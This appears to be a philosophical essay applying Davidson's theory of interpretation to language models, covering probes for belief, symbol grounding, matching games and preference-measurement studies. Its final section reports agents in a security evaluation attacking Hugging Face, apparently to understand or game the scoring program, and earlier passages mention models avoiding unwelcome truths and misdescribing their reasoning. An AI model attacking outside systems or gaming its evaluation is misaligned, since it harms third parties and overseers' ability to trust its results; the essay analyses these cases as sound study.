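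Even if a model can borrow meanings from people, Davidson's guarantee that most beliefs are true does not extend to it. Lucy, for example, can talk about Peano even though her only belief about him is false. It is usually raining when Kurt accepts "Es regnet", but a model that gets "rain" or "Paris" from other people's writing has no similar link between its sentences and what they are about. Engineers could train a model on ordinary text and then on thousands of documents that place Paris in Italy, and its false sentences would still be about Paris. A model's plain statements are likely to be true only if people have mostly written the truth about plain matters and training makes the model follow them. Davidson's argument gives some support to the first condition, although people also write novels and lies, but none to the second.

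### What "Slab!" leaves open

Sita's listeners could see the window, whereas a model that receives only her sentence cannot. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, calculate how much this matters. They write M for the meaning a speaker intends, U for the utterance and C for the context, which includes both the surroundings and the earlier conversation. Uncertainty, or entropy, is written H, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Then

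H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The left side is the listener's uncertainty about the meaning given only the utterance. The right side consists of the uncertainty that would remain given the context as well, and the amount that the context would remove.

Cheng and Cotterell mention Wittgenstein's builder, who shouts "Slab!" to get a slab brought to him. Suppose that on another site the shout is equally likely to mean any of four things: bring a slab, stop bringing slabs, look out for a falling slab, or count the slabs. A listener with only the word has 2 bits of uncertainty. If a glance at the site always settles the question, the context removes all of it. For n possible meanings, the probability p of recovering the right one from the utterance obeys

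p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − h(p)) / log₂(n − 1)

where h(p) is the uncertainty about whether the listener is right. With four equally likely meanings, the best possible p is 0.25, because h(0.25) is about 0.81 and (2 − 0.81) / 1.58 is about 0.75. So the listener can only guess. No amount of training text raises this limit. A second theorem extends the result to meanings that shade into one another, such as colours, by counting a near miss as correct.

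The theorem supports Davidson's more modest complaint that a judge who sees only typed words is missing evidence about what the speaker means. It does not show that a model trained on text cannot know what slabs are. It applies to a listener using any rule for getting from utterances to meanings, including the best one, wherever that rule comes from, so it does not address Davidson's question of what makes a word about slabs in the first place. A fluent English speaker who finds "Slab!" on a scrap of paper faces the same limit as the model, and both do better if the previous page describes the building site.

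### Interpreting from the inside

Unlike Kurt's interpreter, an interpreter of a language model can examine everything that happens inside it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers adapts Lewis's problem about Karl to this situation. His interpreter has to work out what the model believes and wants from its algorithm, its weights (the settings fixed by training), its activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it runs) and relevant facts about its surroundings. Chalmers hopes researchers will eventually build a system that keeps a "thought log" of another system's attitudes. An entry for a chess player might record the goal of winning and a judgment, held with 80 per cent confidence, that a certain queen move will win.

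Chalmers says that Davidson restricted his interpreter to behaviour, but she needed to know about the rain as much as Kurt's responses to it. An interpreter with access to a model's weights can examine what goes on inside it instead of guessing, but she still needs to know what the model responds to. Chalmers allows for this by including the model's surroundings in what the interpreter knows, or by settling for a kind of content that depends only on the model's internal states.

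One experiment he discusses shows how internal evidence can bear on holism. In 2022 Meng and colleagues found the part of a language model that mattered most when it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". After they altered that part, the model produced "Rome" instead, and it also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it did not produce "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome would normally complete both sentences to match that belief. The altered state has some of the connections a belief needs but lacks an obvious one.

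Kenneth Li and colleagues found internal states with closer connections to behavior in a network they trained to play the board game Othello. They could tell from its activations which squares held black or white pieces, and when they changed the activations for one square from black to white, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. Its internal states have the structure of an Othello board, but because the network had received only lists of moves, those states may be about patterns in the lists rather than pieces on a board.

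Chalmers avoids part of this dispute by using a broader notion of attitude, which does not require a mind and under which even a thermostat has a goal.

### Is accuracy a mark of belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for an internal state to count as a belief. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | What the representation must do |
|---|---|
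| Accuracy | Mark mostly true sentences as true, on subjects where the model should know the answers |
| Coherence | Give consistent verdicts on related sentences, such as a sentence and its negation, and the same verdict on rewordings |
| Uniformity | Work in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers |
| Use | Help to determine the model's output in the way a belief would |

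Researchers often look for such states with a probe, a small separate program that learns to sort true sentences from false ones using a model's activations, without seeing the sentences themselves. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that did this very accurately. Levinstein and Herrmann then added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", and accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had detected something other than truth that correlated with it in the original sentences.

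Accuracy is the condition closest to Davidson, and Herrmann and Levinstein themselves compare it to his principle of charity. They restrict it as he did. Someone interpreting a foreign speaker begins with whether there are chairs in the room, not with monetary policy, and someone testing a model should begin with settled facts. But their reasons are more practical than his. They want a model's beliefs to help explain why it does so many tasks well, and true beliefs usually explain success better than false ones.

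They also admit that a model could have terrible beliefs, since engineers control its evidence and could deceive it like Descartes's demon. They consider it defensible to require only reasonable beliefs, much as Lewis did, but reject this for their purposes because reasonableness is harder to test than truth. They call true beliefs a "pragmatic starting point" and expect researchers who have found them to then look for systematically false ones.

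Herrmann and Levinstein list accuracy among the requirements for belief, but it works mainly as a way to find beliefs. Suppose a researcher uses geography and arithmetic to find a representation that meets all four of their conditions, then discovers that most of the medical claims it marks as true are false. If the model relies on this representation when giving medical advice, she should conclude that the model has many false medical beliefs rather than no medical beliefs. Her method assumes that a believer is right about some plain matters, but it does not prove Davidson's stronger claim that any believer must be.

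A probe may separate sentences into two groups without showing which group the model accepts, much as Quine's linguist did not know whether "Evet" meant yes. An easy solution is to assume that the model accepts the group with more true sentences, but other methods don't require the model to be accurate. The researcher can check which group contains "p and q" only when it contains both parts, or can intervene on the model's representations. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards one group makes it recommend the newspaper, that group is probably the one it rejects.

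Testing for accuracy also leaves out the half of Davidson's problem that concerns meaning. A researcher using a probe assumes that "Paris is in France" means to the model what it means to her, and tests only whether the model marks it as true. Because she has to use facts that nobody disputes, she can't easily separate truth from what most people say. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that a probe might be detecting what most Westerners believe, or what is easy to check online, rather than truth.

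### Believing and merely going along

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that probes can distinguish belief from acceptance. To accept something, in Michael Bratman's sense, is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. An engineer designing a bridge may accept that every lorry will be overloaded while believing that most will not be. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one setting to another, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake. Both can guide what a system does and be fairly coherent, so a probe might not tell them apart.

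Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to begin by studying how a model behaves in many settings. They suggest varying its training, instructions, prompts and tools, and how much of the earlier conversation it receives. They borrow the idea from neuroscience, where researchers studying electric fish had been applying signals across the whole body. Those researchers discovered how the fish filter signals from prey only after watching them hunt, which showed that prey signals reach a smaller area of the body.

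Herrmann and Levinstein studied models' activations directly, partly because they thought models had too limited a range of behaviour. A researcher cannot pay a model a dollar for a correct bet, and the models they had in mind did little but produce text. This reason is weaker now that models can use tools. Internal evidence is still valuable because models often misdescribe their own reasoning, but behaviour gives researchers a better idea of what to look for.

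Friedman and Duede's proposal resembles Davidson's wish to see a machine in the open, although this comparison is an inference. The main difference is that they treat conversation as the model's environment, whereas Davidson also wanted both speakers to have things in view that they could respond to.

### Linking "book" to a book

Recent experiments have given models such things to respond to. The researchers were not testing Davidson's theory, so any implications for it are again inferences. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes on what is happening, such as a child taking a book from her mother. They gave each word one code in the notes and an unrelated code in speech, so the models started with no information linking the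 two codes for "book".

They then tested 100 nouns in ten contexts each to see whether, for example, a note mentioning a book made the spoken word "book" easier to predict than a note mentioning something else. It did in two modern kinds of network, and the advantage grew during training. An older kind showed almost no difference. How often the two codes had appeared close together explained the effect well early in training but less well later, so the models were not simply memorising pairs.

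Wu and colleagues also found attention heads that made the connection. Attention heads are parts of the network that carry information from one position in the text to another. After 20,000 training steps, an average of about seven heads in a 12-layer model carried information from the note to the point where the model predicted the spoken word. Surprisal, which is higher the less probable a model finds the correct word, rose from 4.77 to 5.62 when the researchers switched off these heads. It was 4.76 when they switched off the same number of other heads.

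The notes are a weak stand-in for the world because a person has already noticed the book and described it. The models learned to connect two vocabularies. In a second version, Wu and colleagues replaced the notes with photographs that people had discussed, and created the mismatched cases by using software to repaint the region showing the object. The effect was smaller but still clear. Switching off about 34 attention heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off other heads raised it to 8.11.

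The photographs come closer to meeting Davidson's requirement of a shared cause. A book in front of a camera helped to cause both the image the model received and the words people wrote about it. The researchers changed only the region with the book, so the model's prediction must have depended on that region. But the photograph itself is also a shared cause, so the experiment does not show whether the model's word is about books or pictures of books. Also, nobody responded to the model's predictions the way the adult responded when the child called a painted screen a table.

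### Twelve baskets

In a matching game, one person, the director, describes a series of pictures, and a partner, the matcher, has to pick them out in the right order. People quickly develop their own ways of talking about the pictures. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, used 80 conversations recorded in 2001, in which ten pairs of students matched pictures of dogs and baskets. Each pair played four rounds with ten dogs and four with ten baskets, and the matcher also had three extra pictures. Every pair got every picture right, and by the second round they were using about half as many words.

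Wang and colleagues gave the transcripts and pictures to seven models and asked them to do the matcher's job. The three strongest, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, averaged between about 46 and 76 per cent correct, depending on the round and the objects. Models whose weights are public got between 4 and 43 per cent. Guessing would give about 8 per cent. None of the models improved consistently as they read more rounds by the same pair. In a similar study published in 1989, human overhearers improved from about 80 to 90 per cent correct over repeated rounds, although they too did worse than people who took part in the conversation.

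In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) let the model take part in the conversation, because an overhearer cannot ask what the director means. They had 89 pairs play four rounds of a matching game by text chat. The director described 12 baskets, and the matcher picked them out from 16. Either a person or OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played each role, in every combination.

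| Director and matcher | Pairs | Average change in accuracy per round, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Person and person | 32 | +4.0 |
| Person and model | 22 | −1.1 (no clear change) |
| Model and person | 17 | −15.3 |
| Model and model | 18 | −5.3 |

The descriptions in the third row shortened about as quickly as those between two people, by roughly 37 words a round, but they kept fewer of the words from the previous round, and accuracy fell sharply. Two people who shorten "the rectangular one with the handle" to "the rectangular one" are relying on what they have already agreed on, and a model that shortens its description without keeping the agreed words loses the benefit of that agreement.

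These are real failures to use a partner's responses, but Davidson's theory does not imply that poor players mean nothing. A visitor with little English might do badly at the same game and still know what baskets are. The stronger models in Wang and colleagues' study were right far more often than chance would predict, so their choices did depend on what they read about the pictures. The later experiment also tested only one model, with its built-in reasoning turned off to make it reply quickly.

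Other results suggest that the failure depends on the task. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Jones and colleagues in which pairs of models matched abstract shapes over 50 rounds. The pairs of models became more accurate, as did pairs of people, but pairs of one person and one model did poorly. Both partners learned after each choice whether it was right, which may have helped the models correct themselves. The mixed pairs' poor results fit Davidson's idea that triangulation works only between creatures that find the same things similar, though the experiment does not show that differences in what the partners found similar were the cause.

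## Measuring what language models prefer, 2025–2026

A standard language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, but engineers can build a program around it that stores observations, memories and plans as text. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call such programs language agents and argue that they have beliefs and desires. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues filled with language agents in 2023. The researchers gave one agent the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what they would like to do, and used their answers in its plans. An observer who didn't know about the party could hardly explain why the agent had those conversations.

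### Did the agent want a party?

Whether the agent has desires depends on what a desire is. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini review the main theories and find that most allow the agent to have desires.

| Theory | What a desire for a party requires | Does the agent qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | Being disposed to act in ways that would bring about a party if one's beliefs were true | Yes |
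| Interpretationism | Behaviour that makes sense in light of that desire and some beliefs | Yes |
| Representationalism | An inner representation of a party that helps to cause the right behaviour | Yes, a sentence in its memory |
| Lewis's functionalism | A state that does what common sense says desires do | Yes |
| Psychofunctionalism | A state that works as desires do in a scientific theory of the human mind | Perhaps not |
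| Hedonic theory | Being disposed to feel pleasure when there seems to be a party | Not if it lacks consciousness |

They place Davidson in the second row. His 1980 method would work on the agent, but he would also have asked about its history, as he did with Swampman. Two residents of Smallville can discuss the same party and respond to each other's remarks, but the model inside them learned the word "party" from human writing before either of them existed. The agent's goal also began as a sentence the researchers wrote, and Davidson would have wanted to know whether the goal could fade after enough refusals.

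Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then argue that language agents may have wellbeing, partly because many philosophers think a person's life goes well when they get what they want. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* (2025) replies that the leading theories of wellbeing do not imply that current systems have it. Veit argues in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* that welfare requires sentience.

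In this debate, the philosopher Chris Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to get something from being genuinely attracted to it. Warren Quinn had imagined being disposed to turn on any radio he saw was off. Someone with that disposition need not find anything appealing about a playing radio. Experiments on language models measure dispositions to choose, so they leave open whether a model is genuinely attracted to what it chooses.

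### Five hundred outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the preferences of 23 models fit together. They compiled 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually repeated each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the outcomes.

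They then looked for numbers that would explain the choices. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they gave each outcome a range of utilities in the shape of a bell curve, with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the kayak has a mean of 1, ten dollars has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the kayak about 84 per cent of the time.

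These numbers predicted choices more accurately for more capable models than for less capable ones. More capable models also produced fewer cycles, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to ten dollars, and ten dollars to a kayak. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in about a quarter of sets of three options, but the largest models did so in fewer than 1 per cent. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

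Another test resembles Jeffrey's rule about weighted averages. Suppose two Democrats are equally likely to win the US presidency in 2028, and a model gives one victory a utility of 3 and the other a utility of 1. It should give "A Democrat wins" a utility of 2. More capable models came closer to following this rule. They also came closer to valuing steps such as working hard by where those steps would lead. This pattern broke down when the researchers used unrealistic odds, such as hard work reducing the chance of promotion.

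### What the method takes for granted

Mazeika and colleagues do not cite Davidson, so any comparison with his method is an inference. Like him, they work from preferences to a scale of values, but they start at a much later stage of the process.

| Step | Davidson's interpreter | Mazeika and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting evidence | She learns which of two sentences Kurt would rather have true | They record whether the model answers "A" or "B" |
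| Understanding the sentences | She does not know what they mean | They assume the sentences mean to the model what they mean to an English speaker |
| Finding logical words | She looks for a word that behaves like "not both" | They already know these words |
| Measuring belief | She calculates it from Kurt's preferences | They state the odds or let the model estimate them |
| Connecting words with the world | She looks for what causes Kurt to accept a sentence | They have no such step |

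The assumption about meaning matters even in the choice between a kayak and an account with ten terabytes of storage. A model that chooses the kayak may take "you" to mean itself, the person asking, or a character in a story. It may also be giving the answer that most people would give. The model's answer depends on both what it takes the sentence to mean and what it prefers, so a researcher who is wrong about the meaning could wrongly conclude that the model wants a kayak.

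Some of the evidence supports the researchers' assumption. When they translated the outcomes into six other languages, including Arabic and Korean, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, ranked them in much the same way. So its choices did not depend only on the English wording. But the model learned all seven languages from text, so the translations cannot show whether its preference is about kayaks or about what people write about them.

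### The option of having no preference

Mazeika and colleagues reported disturbing values in GPT-4o, which would apparently trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice had produced the ranking of nationalities. When they asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on a four-point scale, which forced it to favour one side, it ranked the countries unequally. On a five-point scale with a neutral middle, it chose "no preference" for every pair.

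In other tests on five models, Khan and colleagues changed only the format of survey questions, either reversing the order of the possible answers or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often moved the answers by more than one standard deviation of the differences between countries. When the models compared job applicants' letters, asking the models to explain their reasoning first also shifted many of the ratings.

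The neutral answers do not prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally. Its makers may have trained it to give that answer, and a manager who claims to treat all applicants alike may still favour some of them when he has to choose. But the exchange rate of ten to one is not a direct measure of prejudice either. Mazeika and colleagues calculated such rates by fitting a curve to the utility of N lives from each country:

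U(N) = a ln N + b

If a is the same for two countries, N₁ lives from the first have the same utility as N₂ lives from the second when N₁/N₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁)/a). When b₂ − b₁ is 0.46, this ratio is about 1.6 to 1 if a is 1, but about 10 to 1 if a is 0.2. So a model that hardly responds to the number of lives can seem to value one nationality far above another, even if its preference between equal numbers is slight.

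Mazeika and colleagues had tested whether GPT-4o's utilities changed when they added typing errors, relabeled the options, or put long stretches of computer code before the question. The utilities changed little. The criticism is therefore strongest on the missing neutral option, because none of these tests added one.

### Is always answering "A" a sign of indifference?

When a model has no clear preference between two outcomes, it may answer "A" whichever outcome comes first. GPT-4o tended to do this, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this habit as a way to express indifference when the question forces a choice. They average the answers from both orders, so a constant "A" counts as an even split between the outcomes. With this averaging, the fitted utilities predict other choices better.

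They are applying the principle of charity, though they do not call it that. They find a reading on which the model is consistent and defend it by its overall fit, as Davidson recommended. The reading is reasonable, but it removes a kind of inconsistency from the data before anyone measures the model's consistency.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, treat the habit of picking the same letter less generously. They measure cycles using the choices as the models made them, because they regard a preference that depends on the order of the options as incoherent, whatever causes it. They still found fewer cycles in more capable models. When they left out the models with the strongest habits of this kind, the trend weakened for questions and was no longer clear for occupational tasks. Some of the apparent growth in coherence may therefore come from a decline in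 this habit.

### Saying and choosing

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared what 24 models say they value with what they choose. The models first judged pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, then chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. The researchers used each set of answers to rank 16 values and measured how well the two rankings matched, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none.

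Forcing models to choose in both parts gave very mixed results. When they could answer "depends" or "equal preference" about abstract values but still had to choose in the dilemmas, the match improved, rising from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. When they could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the match fell to around zero or below for many models because so few definite choices remained. Reminding models of their own stated ranking before the dilemmas did not reliably improve the match, and worsened it for the Claude models. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier research in which the apparent coherence of models' values also depended strongly on how researchers elicited them.

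Davidson could accept these results, since he thought attitudes become less definite as preferences become less orderly. An interpreter who insists on a complete ranking may attribute one to the model that it does not have. But a model that declines to rank truthfulness and privacy may still have firm preferences about other things.

The dilemmas were also hypothetical, and the models faced no consequences for their choices. Wang and colleagues therefore made 20 models carry out, or at least begin, whichever task they chose. In one experiment, a model could choose to do a set number of items or twice as many. More capable models, in particular, chose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work of similar length, such as inventing metaphors.

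In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Nearly all of them liked best the questions researchers designed to elicit the kind of writing models produce when they can write about anything. They avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The fitted scores imply that, other things equal, a model would choose such a question over one with a comfortable answer only about one time in seven.

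Wang and colleagues compare their design, in which a model must perform the task it chooses, to economics experiments that give people a reason to choose sincerely. Someone who has to eat the dish she orders has such a reason because she already cares what she eats. But a model that cared about nothing could also choose a task and perform it, so the requirement cannot show that the model cares. It does show that the model's choices are connected to what it does next, which an answer about a kayak does not show.

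### Agreement with whom?

Coherent preferences can still be incorrect. The man who prefers nuclear war to peace would show no cycles in his preferences, and his utilities would predict his choices perfectly. Many of the preferences that Wang and colleagues found are not obviously correct or incorrect. A dislike of alphabetical lists seems no more mistaken than a taste for raw eel. Avoiding unwelcome truths seems more likely to be a mistake, because people often need answers they will not enjoy. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on human approval produced this preference, but they had no versions of the models from before that training to compare.

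Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities, which they tentatively attribute to overlapping training text. If so, the agreement is weak evidence that the shared values are right, just as twenty newspapers with the same story are little better evidence than one if they all copied it from the same agency. Agreement between models and people is weak evidence for the same reason.

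A defender of Myers could say that the text connects models with value indirectly, because people outraged by cruel acts wrote about them and engineers trained models on that writing. But prejudice reaches models the same way. Mazeika and colleagues also showed that training can redirect a model's preferences. They simulated an assembly of citizens by having a language model play people with profiles drawn from US census data, then trained a small model to match the assembly's preferences. Its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. They call this figure accuracy, but it measures agreement with six simulated voters on each question, and the training would presumably have worked just as well if the assembly had preferred nuclear war.

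Researchers could test the correctness of a model's desires more directly by using plain cases, as Herrmann and Levinstein did for belief. They might ask the model whether a child's recovery from an illness is better than a free kayak. Capable models would probably do well, but engineers train them to give answers that people approve of, so a high score would not show that every agent must have largely correct desires. Nor would it refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about which machines are possible.

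### A motive for the attack on Hugging Face

Investigators sometimes have to work out what a model wants from what it has already done. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. The investigators relied on transcripts of the agents' work, but 7 per cent of those they examined were not genuine, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

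METR's explanation has the same form as the one the woman at the window gave for the stranger's umbrella, although applying Davidson's ideas to it is an inference. To read the transcripts, the investigators had to assume that the agents were using words in their usual senses, were right about much of their situation, and were acting for some purpose. Charity can also help decide between motives. If agents kept looking for details of the scoring that could not lead them to the answers, a wish to understand the scorer would explain their behaviour better than a wish to steal them.

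The same principle could mislead an investigator. About 700 agents took part, and someone looking for a single coherent purpose might find one where there were several. The reasons an agent gives in a transcript may also not be the ones it acted on. Charity about values favours flattering descriptions. "Wanting to understand the scorer" sounds like curiosity, but the agent might only want a higher score. Grandy's principle of humanity would suggest that motive, because many people taking a test would have it, but training may have given the agents aims that no human test-taker has.

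To help separate these motives, researchers could give the agents a full description of the scoring program in a sealed environment and watch what they did next. If the agents lost interest, they probably wanted the information for its own sake, and if they used it to raise their scores, they probably wanted it for that purpose. Either result would make their behaviour easier to understand, but neither would show that what they wanted justified an attack on another company.
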